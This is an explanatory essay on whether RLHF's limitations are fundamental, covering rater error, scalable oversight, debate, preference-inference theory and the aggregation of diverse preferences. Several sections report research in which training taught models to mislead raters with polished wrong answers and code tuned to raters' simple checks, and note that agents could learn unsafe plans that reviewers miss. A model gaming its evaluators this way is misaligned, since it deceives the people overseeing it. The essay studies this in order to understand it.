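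When error is measured against the truth, the raters' shared mistake counts as bias, which statisticians call reducible. But a larger or better reward model trained on the same ratings would reproduce the mistake more faithfully. Only different information would reduce the error, such as ratings from people who know better or a result that doesn't come from ratings. How much error is irreducible also depends on the model's inputs. If those inputs showed which rater was tired, the reward model could predict some of the slips that otherwise look like noise.

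## Does the limit lie in human judgment?

In the body-heat example, adding raters cancelled out their random errors but not the mistake they all shared. Casper and colleagues go further, describing two limitations as fundamental: people judge hard tasks badly even with plenty of time, and a system trained to win approval can learn to mislead them. Researchers have since tested the second claim fairly directly. The first is harder to test because scoring a rater requires someone who already knows the right answer.

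### Mistakes that training can find

Suppose that at the start, 50% of a chatbot's answers are correct, 45% are wrong and clumsy, and 5% are wrong but polished, with a confident tone and a list of references. Raters approve 80% of the correct answers, 20% of the clumsy ones and 90% of the polished ones, so they approve 27% of all wrong answers. The reward model learns these approval rates exactly and uses them as scores. The chatbot then follows the earlier formula for the ideal policy under a drift penalty $\beta$.

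| Drift penalty | Correct answers | Answers that raters approve | Wrong answers that raters approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 54% | 27% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 78% | 82% | 89% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 58% | 84% | 90% |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 6% | 89% | 90% |

Mild training helps because it removes clumsy errors. More intense training then replaces correct answers with polished wrong ones, while approval keeps rising. The raters' standards never change, but they end up approving 90% of wrong answers because the chatbot now makes few of the errors they could catch.

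If the same raters had approved 27% of wrong answers regardless of polish, their error rate before training would have been identical, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the chatbot would answer correctly 99.5% of the time, and harder training would only raise that figure. The average error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of how much damage the errors will do. The damage depends on whether raters approve some kind of wrong answer more often than the right one, and whether the chatbot can learn to produce such answers.

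Real raters seem to have weaknesses of this kind. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating chatbot answers over three rounds tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Adding references is much easier for a chatbot to learn than answering correctly.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) had people look for flaws in summaries written by a language model. According to the survey by Casper and colleagues, the evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. The survey cites this as evidence that people can't judge hard tasks, but anyone who can follow a passage could in principle spot a false statement about it. The result is good evidence that unlimited time doesn't produce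 a thorough check. It is weaker evidence for the explanation in the survey's appendix, that human intelligence is limited.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used questions that have known answers but that ordinary people struggle with. Scalable oversight means methods that help people supervise systems whose work they can't judge unaided. The study used a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the participants but less than the experts whose knowledge is used to mark the answers. Participants answered timed questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant. The instructions suggested asking it for quotations and searching the text to check that they were real, and resetting it several times because it rarely contradicted its own earlier mistakes. People who worked this way did substantially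 better than either they or the assistant did alone. The experiment is often cited on both sides of the question of whether human judgment is the limit, because the unaided participants struggled and a very simple form of help made a large difference.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They trained two small, seven-billion-parameter models, one to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its choices, and the other to write programs. The raters were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students with Python experience. They judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for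 correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model fitted to ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

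The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three set-ups. The last column covers only the items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in that column doesn't come from a change in which items it failed. In the first set-up, raters did worse than chance after training. They didn't put in less effort. On programs they spent slightly longer after training, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

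Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy then improved, and the models' wrong answers misled raters far less often. The training algorithm therefore worked, and the problem was in the reward. For the passage questions, that problem could come from the human ratings or from the reward model's imitation of them. The programming result is less ambiguous because it involved no reward model. The researchers had noticed that raters typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Raters' verdicts correlated with that reward at 0.59, almost as strongly as with each other's verdicts (0.63) and more strongly than with the programs' actual correctness (0.49).

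The time limits matter to whether the problem is fundamental. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, somewhat under 4,000 words, and hardly anyone can read that carefully in three minutes. The benchmark's correct answers came from panels of three to five people with no time limit. So people could answer these questions, and the experiment shows how training exploits hurried judgment. Wen and colleagues didn't test how much of the effect would remain with more time or more capable raters.

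### How well people judge newer models

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written in reply to users, with online research allowed. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine reached 87.7%. The fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how much those judgments agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

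The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with those sentences. Showing search results and quotations, without the AI's verdict, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Raters who also saw the AI's verdict and confidence relied on them too much. But as raters improved with practice, the plain evidence stopped helping, and the more leading forms of help made them worse.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on harder material, including conversations with deceptive models and possibly unsafe plans for AI agents. They chose tasks that were difficult for AI models, so the scores are a poor guide to AI's general accuracy. Committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of items and the AI model, Anthropic's Sonnet, on 65.3%, but the committees and the model were often wrong on different items. If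 someone could always tell which to trust, accuracy would reach 78.0%.

Across 260 ways of combining human and AI answers, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two alone. AI help also changed which mistakes people made. One method showed raters three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged at 61.7%, but human accuracy on questions the AI got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A second method split the task into smaller questions, with most of the answers already filled in. It raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but human accuracy on questions the AI got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

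That's a bad tradeoff if people are supposed to catch a model's mistakes. On detailed plans that were unsafe, unaided committees gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. These are comparisons between groups of raters and don't establish that the help caused the drop. But they fit a concern in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, that raters who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

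Expertise doesn't remove the difficulty of judging AI output. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements about what a piece of code should do. They accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were similarly confident in both cases. Poor explanations seemed to lower their accuracy while raising their confidence.

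All of these experiments need an answer key. Jain and colleagues took theirs from other human raters working to a higher standard, and Shi and colleagues required labels backed by experts or curated keys. The results therefore cover only questions that somebody could settle, while Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with superhuman work, where nobody could. People will presumably judge that work less accurately, but these experiments don't test that, or whether AI help would close the gap.

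### Telling what people want from what they get wrong

Suppose raters keep choosing answers that repeat the body-heat myth. They may want the truth but hold a false belief, or they may like answers that match what their parents told them. Both explanations predict the same choices, but only the first gives a developer a reason to train the chatbot to contradict them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a "planner" $p$, which turns wants into behaviour, including any mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The one-line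 proof defines a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the person wants. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually do. The second part of the argument is that this fails too, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

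- The person wants nothing and behaves this way mechanically.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite of everything they do.

Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation probably needs more, because it must also record how strongly each bias affects each choice. For instance, people will pay more or less for goods after thinking of an irrelevant number, and a full account would have to include why this happens more with chocolate than with wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible explanation is more complex, and they call this a conjecture. They do prove that if a sensible explanation fits, its mirror image, with both the wants and the planner reversed, also fits and is about equally simple.

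Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and only four tens would beat her. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and is relying on the odds, which favour her. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens. The two motives are opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same call. Most of us would work out her motive by watching her on other occasions, such as when she knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we'd be relying on assumptions about how people's wants and beliefs affect what they do.

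Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and RLHF already makes one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, every departure from what people value counts as random noise, so any mistake that most raters share counts as something they value. Other assumptions would do better on the body-heat myth. A developer could assume that raters who were told to pick the accurate answer were trying to do so, or that choices people make after consulting a reference book reveal more than choices they make without it. Under either assumption, the myth would count as an error. Neither follows from the ratings, because a rater who switches answers after reading the book might just like agreeing with books. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at the process that produces a choice. If we could read the steps Alice follows and knew what they referred to, we could see whether she was calculating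 odds or reading Bob's mood.

The theorem rules out learning values from behaviour with no assumptions at all, but a developer with roughly correct assumptions may still get a roughly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) identifies mild conditions under which the error in the learned reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the human. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), the learned rewards were better when the noise in people's choices was estimated from real data, even when people also had systematic biases. Overestimating people's rationality seriously damaged the learned rewards. A method that put better assumptions into the reward model would still be RLHF.

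### Finding a flaw and confirming one

RLHF depends on it being easier to judge an output than to produce one. A diner can tell that a soup is bad without knowing how to cook. The experiments with summaries and assertions show that judging can also be hard, but they mostly asked people to find errors unaided. Confirming an error that someone else has pointed out seems to be much easier.

In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. Human researchers examined them all and confirmed 263, more than four per paper. When the researchers planted 90 mistakes in papers, the checker found 60% of them. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in proofs written by AI, and two experts with mathematical training confirmed 26. They rejected the other three, where the judge had mistaken the omission of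 a case found in a longer human proof for an error.

AI critics can also help with ordinary rating. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, raters found more flaws when they could see critiques written by a model, without taking appreciably longer. The biggest increase was in minor flaws, but they also found more major and critical ones. The raters edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used, which could mean that the critiques were good or that the raters were deferring to them.

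AI reviewers can also check things that human reviewers don't have the patience for. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the authors' code, and one said a human reviewer wouldn't have opened it. But another admitted to not having read all the code to confirm the AI's criticism, and a third had checked a criticism by asking another AI tool.

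Another proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to attack. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges recorded their beliefs before the debate, so that its effect could be separated from what they already knew. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left them wrong more than four times in ten. On related subtopics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Weaker AI models acting as judges didn't correct themselves in the same way.

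Debate can also produce training data. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a method that uses the judge's verdict on a proposed answer as the reward. It also summarises 2025 work by Engels and colleagues, who compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but success fell in every game as the system became stronger.

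Some work can be checked without a human judge. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step, unaffected by a confident tone. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement says what it is meant to say, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. Tests provide a weaker check for code. The programming benchmark that Wen and colleagues used has 34 tests per problem on average, and they counted a solution as correct if it passed all of them. Replacing human judges with a program therefore solves the problem for some tasks, but it also means leaving RLHF, which is consistent with the survey's view that the solution lies outside it.

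### When the helper is an AI

Casper and colleagues accept that AI feedback is cheap and may be useful, but argue that it can't be a complete solution because of what they call a bootstrapping problem. If people need an AI helper because they can't judge the work themselves, they also need a way to ensure that the helper is aligned. The helper learned from data that people produced, so it may share their mistakes, and it may also make mistakes that people don't. In three experiments the survey cites, people disagreed with AI feedback in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that a more powerful model might exploit an AI overseer that isn't robustly aligned.

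An AI helper may also not be good enough. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards applied to people. The two leading models averaged 65%. Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks and found that none met the standard expected of an employee. Both tests measured how well models do the work, so they can't settle how well the models would judge it. But a developer can't assume that a model's verdicts would meet a standard that its own work doesn't.

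Several AI judges can also share a blind spot. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), human experts and ten models from five families scored creative proposals written by teams with access to AI. The models' scores agreed with one another and, like the experts' scores, showed that AI access improved the proposals. But only the experts' scores showed lower originality and fit when teams got the AI late in the process. Leaving out the models most closely related to the teams' AI assistant changed little. Shi and colleagues likewise found that Sonnet's errors overlapped more with Gemini's than with people's.

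The bootstrapping problem is less serious when raters don't have to trust the helper. Bowman and colleagues told participants to look up the assistant's quotations in the text, and Jain and colleagues got their best results by giving raters evidence without a verdict. An untrustworthy helper can still leave things out, which a rater may not notice, but it is much harder to deceive a rater with a false claim when they can check the source. This kind of help depends on a source that the rater can understand, which becomes less likely as the work gets harder.

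### How the claims fare under the five tests

One test of whether a limitation is tractable is whether the fix would still be RLHF. It would be when raters can confirm a flaw that an AI critic points out, because the feedback still comes from a person. The difficulty of judging those tasks therefore looks tractable, despite the survey's "fundamental" label. The label seems right for work that people can't follow even with help, although nobody has proved that every form of help must fail. Gaming is fundamental by this test if a fix has to remove every mistake that a model could exploit, since raters will always make some.

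Much of what Wen and colleagues measured probably wouldn't survive unlimited resources, because panels without a time limit had already answered the same questions. More time alone wasn't enough for raters checking summaries, but a developer with unlimited money could also pay for specialists and critics. The ambiguity between values and errors would remain, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour wouldn't resolve it. This makes it the best-supported limit of the three.

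The ambiguity affects any method that infers what people want from what they do, including learning from demonstrations, the setting Armstrong and Mindermann originally studied. Gaming can affect any method that trains a system on people's verdicts. Training on formal proofs or thorough software tests avoids gaming, so the problem isn't universal, but most of what people ask chatbots to do has no such check.

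**How much optimization can the reward take?** The case against human judgment is strongest on this test. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, one ordinary training run on a small model raised approval by 6 to 14 points with almost no gain in accuracy. Assisted raters might withstand more optimization, but Jain and Shi and their colleagues didn't train a model against their assisted raters. Their accuracy figures are therefore like the first row of the polished-answer table, before optimization has begun to exploit the raters' weaknesses.

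Whether the remaining error is acceptable depends on the use. Getting 91.3% of factual verdicts right may be good enough for training a general-purpose chatbot, especially if the errors are scattered, but it would be a poor safeguard for AI agents that can do serious harm. Unaided committees missed about one in ten of the detailed unsafe plans that Shi and colleagues showed them, and training an agent to get its plans approved would reward it for writing more of the kind they miss.

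## Does the limit lie in reducing human goals to a single number?

Even if raters never made a mistake, a standard reward model would reduce everything they thought about an answer to one number. Casper and colleagues doubt that one number can represent one person's values or those of a diverse society, for largely separate reasons. The doubts about individuals come from decision theory, which studies when pursuing a goal is equivalent to maximizing a number. Those about societies come from social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences into a group decision, as voting does.

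### What one person's goals must look like

Whether a single number can capture one person's goals depends on the reward hypothesis, which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal. Casper and colleagues doubt this, citing *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, by Skalse and Abate, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022). But *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* works out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, rather than refuting it.

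They start from a person's preferences among histories, which are complete records of what an agent observed and did, and among gambles over histories. Their first four conditions come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
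- **Independence.** Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity.** If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, there are some odds at which a gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

If someone's preferences meet all four conditions, we can give every history a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the number, but this reward may depend on everything that happened before. Most reinforcement learning assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, so Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap in value between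 them by a factor γ that depends only on that step. They prove that a goal fits a Markov reward exactly when it meets all five conditions.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe goals that don't fit a single reward signal. In one example, an agent chooses between a certain 5 points and a 50% chance of 11 points, with nothing otherwise. The gamble averages 5.5 points, so an agent that maximizes expected reward takes it, but a cautious person might well prefer the 5. A natural fix is to value each total at its square root, so that each extra point adds less. The certain option is then worth $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the gamble $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{11} \approx 1.66$.

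The same cautious person would gamble if they had already earned 100 points, because the certain option would then be worth $\sqrt{105} \approx 10.25$ and the gamble $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{111} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{100} \approx 10.27$. The right choice depends on earlier earnings, which a Markov reward can't take into account unless the agent's current situation records them. Skalse and Abate prove a more general result: if two Markov rewards rank every possible history in the same order, their totals differ only by a constant and a change of scale, provided that the agent doesn't discount the future too steeply. No Markov reward can therefore produce totals that are the square roots of another's.

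### One score for a whole answer

A chatbot's reward model usually reads the question and the finished answer before it gives a score. Because it has the whole history, the first four conditions are enough. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure of a similar risk-averse goal to the fifth condition alone. Skalse and Abate allow an exception for tree-shaped settings, where only one route leads to each point. Writing an answer is such a setting, because only one sequence of words leads to any given partial answer. Skalse and Abate object that designing a suitable reward would take detailed knowledge of the environment, but a reward model that reads the finished text doesn't need that knowledge. A developer who wants caution can apply the square root to the final score.

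Goals about a chatbot's overall record are harder to express. Suppose a developer is choosing among four chatbots and wants the most helpful one that gives harmful answers no more than 1% of the time.

| Chatbot | Average helpfulness | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 0% |
| Blunt | 8 | 2% |
| Careful, but refuses half of all questions | 2.5 | 0% |
| Blunt, but refuses half of all questions | 4 | 1% |

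The developer prefers the careful chatbot to the blunt one because the blunt one breaks the limit. But if both refuse half of all questions, the blunt one meets the limit and is more helpful, so the preference reverses, which violates independence. If each answer gets one score and a chatbot's value is its average score, adding the same refusals to both can't change which chatbot ranks higher. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can combine several rewards only as a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, this rules out strict priorities, hard limits and judging a system by its worst result.

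The developer can still subtract a penalty for harm and raise it until the harm rate falls below 1%. Skalse and Abate accept that some Markov reward makes any single target policy optimal, as long as the policy always does the same thing in the same situation. They think the full ranking of policies matters more because training rarely reaches the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. That seems right for large chatbots, which developers stop training early. But the developer could also train separate reward models for helpfulness and harm and use an existing algorithm that treats the harm limit as a constraint. This would keep all three parts of RLHF.

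Another problem is that some instructions concern what could happen as well as what does. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction to remain *able* to return to the starting point. Similarly, a coding agent might be told never to leave a project in a state that the user can't restore. They prove that in any one environment some ordinary reward expresses such a goal, but that no single ordinary reward does so in every environment. The reward model for an agent that works on thousands of different computers therefore needs information about each one, such as whether a backup exists, and a developer can provide that within RLHF.

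The reward hypothesis therefore gives rather little support to the survey's "fundamental" label for the individual case, at least for chatbots that answer questions. Completeness may be the more troublesome condition. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference, which might happen when someone weighs justice against mercy. A rating screen with two buttons records a choice in both cases, so the reward model's training data doesn't distinguish them.

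One person's preferences can also vary with context. Someone may want short answers on workdays and long ones at the weekend. If the data doesn't record the day, the effect on the reward model is the same as if two raters disagreed.

### Pooling comparisons from people who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat all these situations as cases of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what day it is or which instructions the rater followed. They prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a long-established voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

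With only two answers, Borda count amounts to majority rule. In the survey's example above, option A was always worth 1, while raters valued option B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest. B averaged 4 but lost 60% of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry formula puts A ahead by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points. A would lead by the same amount even if B were sometimes worth a million instead of 10, because the formula uses only how often each option wins. If a chatbot starts out giving each option half the time, this small lead is enough for training with a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ to raise A's share to 98%. The average value to raters then falls from 2.5 to about 1.05.

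The example depends on raters always choosing the option they value more. If they chose with the randomness that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, the 60% who value B at 0 would still pick it 27% of the time, and B would win 56% of all comparisons.

Now suppose that 40% of *raters* value B at 10 and the other 60% value it at 0, and that nobody has overlooked anything. The comparisons and scores don't change. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. It could tell them about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, while low-income students may never hear of a grant they need.

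If raters have overlooked B's merits, B is clearly the better option, but if they disagree about its value, someone has to decide whether a large gain for 40% of people outweighs a small loss for 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. The expected-utility theorem doesn't settle the question, because it determines each person's utilities only up to an added constant and a change of scale. A person's choices can show that B matters ten times as much to them as A, relative to some baseline, but not whether B matters more to them than to somebody else.

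### Why more comparisons don't help

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons aren't always enough to determine which option has the higher average value. In the A-and-B example, suppose the 40% who like B value it at 1.5 rather than 10. B's average drops from 4 to 0.6, below A's, but the comparisons stay the same because those raters still choose B and everyone else still chooses A.

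Numerical ratings would distinguish the two situations. If raters report their values accurately, a reward model fitted to the ratings by least squares gives the average, which is 4 in one situation and 0.6 in the other. The survey lists numerical ratings as a type of feedback RLHF can use, so this part of the problem comes from comparisons rather than from RLHF or from having a single score. But raters use number scales inconsistently and may also exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count already gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, and averaged ratings would reward anyone who gave a 10 to every answer they slightly preferred.

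Pooling does little harm in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same pattern of noise to the value of every answer and that noise isn't too unusual. Random slips can meet this condition, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because income affects the value of information about the grant far more than the value of advice on essays.

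It's difficult to tell from ordinary preference data whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different tastes. Casper and colleagues report agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three projects published between 2020 and 2022. A rate of about 70% fits a population in which everyone has the same taste but picks the better answer only 82% of the time. It also fits one in which 82% of people always prefer one answer and 18% always prefer the other. Asking raters to compare the same answers twice would distinguish these cases, because raters who make mistakes would agree with themselves about 70% of the time, while raters with fixed preferences would always do so.

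Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that common estimation methods can't use anonymous comparisons to estimate how much people's rewards differ, but that this becomes possible when pairs of labels from the same person are linked. A developer could record those links at almost no cost.

### When there are more than two answers

Shirali and colleagues also show how Borda count can favour an answer that nobody wants much. Three groups of equal size value summaries of different lengths as follows.

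| Summary | Group that likes long ones | Group that likes short ones | Group that slightly prefers medium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

If people always choose the summary they value more, the medium summary beats each of the others in two thirds of comparisons. It also ranks first if people choose randomly according to the Bradley–Terry model, though it then wins only 50.3% of the time. However, it has the lowest average value.

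Choosing the medium summary may not be a mistake. It is the only one that gives every group something, so anyone who cares most about the worst-off group would choose it too. But Shirali and colleagues argue that comparisons can't support a rule that favours that group. Adding five to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards gives the same ranking whichever of the equally valid scores a developer uses. The developer must still choose the weights, and Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights for everyone.

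Borda count also depends on how often raters see each alternative. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups disagree about two answers, and a third answer makes up 2% of the data. Raising its share to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two. They then estimated rewards for 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, treating the possible responses as alternatives. In 306 of them, or 20%, they could change the Borda ranking by changing how often each alternative appeared, and in 136 they could change which response came first. A company that collects extra comparisons about one kind of answer may therefore change how its reward model ranks the others, even with unlimited data.

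### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that predict a range of values for each answer instead of one value. They tested these on the Anthropic project's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The data given to the reward models didn't show which kind each comparison was, so the rater's task was the hidden context. They also collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and paired a harmful answer to each with a safe one. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and how often its scores matched raters' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary questions.

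| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Predicted range, both, scored by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Predicted range, both, scored near its bottom end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each answer by the first percentile of its predicted values, not from predicting a range alone. That score is close to the worst case, so it marks down answers that do well on one standard and badly on the other. The low figure for the harmlessness data isn't much of an achievement, because that reward model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on the cautious scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scores would withstand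 optimization.

This method is still RLHF because it uses the same comparisons and gives the chatbot one number per answer, although that number comes from a model that represents disagreement.

Other researchers keep the scores separate for longer. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate objectives and aims for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning no change could make one group better off without making another worse off. Many policies usually meet that standard, including some that serve one group and ignore the rest, so someone still has to choose among them.

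Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each group, averaging the models' scores and using the result to relabel the data. In a simpler test, they simulated three types of rater who preferred answers of different lengths. An ordinary reward model ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the true average 89.6% of the time, compared with 93.9% for a model trained only on labels that all three types agreed on. To get those labels, the researchers resampled the simulated choices until all three types agreed. This approach needs much more labelling, since every type of rater has to judge each pair.

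Averaging also gives more weight to people who choose more consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who picks one answer over another 95% of the time has a reward gap of about three points between the two, and someone who picks it 73% of the time has a gap of about one point. The first person therefore counts about three times as much in the average, though they may not care more about the answer.

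### A reward model for each person

Personalised reward models avoid the need to average users' preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal replies and another who prefers casual ones. A shared reward scores the two styles about equally and satisfies neither user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, had already developed reward models that allow for such differences.

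It is less clear whether real preference data contains stable personal tastes. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's reward into a shared part and a personal part. They applied the method to two datasets that record who made each choice: PRISM, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment, with 15,000 from five countries. On a sample of 200 people from Community Alignment, the full model predicted about 67% of unseen choices, compared with 64% for the general-purpose reward model it started from. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

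The method can find personal tastes when they exist. Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users, some with opposite tastes, and each user's own reward predicted their choices far better than another user's reward did. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But on real data, adapting the model to a new person using five comparisons made its predictions less accurate than the shared reward alone, by about 1.2 points. LoRe's developers had reported higher accuracy for that earlier method, but they told Eldagla and colleagues that a preprocessing bug had affected those figures.

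One explanation is that most disagreement in these datasets is noise, or depends on the particular question rather than on lasting tastes. If so, a single shared reward loses less than critics fear. Another is that the method missed some of what people disagree about, because it represents each answer using the internal features of an existing reward model that predicts general preferences, and those features may be incomplete. Eldagla and colleagues say their tests don't rule out weaker preferences or ones that the data encodes differently.

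*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on questions where personal taste should matter. For each of 2,830 questions, an AI model wrote one answer that met criteria specific to the person asking and one that deliberately avoided them. Human checkers rated both kinds of answer highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though those that avoided the criteria scored slightly lower. The best reward model picked the answer that met the criteria 75.94% of the time on its strongest subject, where guessing would get 50%. Five models that the researchers fine-tuned, most with personalisation methods, scored from about 49% to 68%.

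These results are weak evidence against personalisation, because the test gave the methods little information about each user. In the main comparison, the reward models didn't see the user's profile, and the dataset has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods that normally learn from several. They suggest that the scores above 50% mostly reflect what people's criteria have in common.

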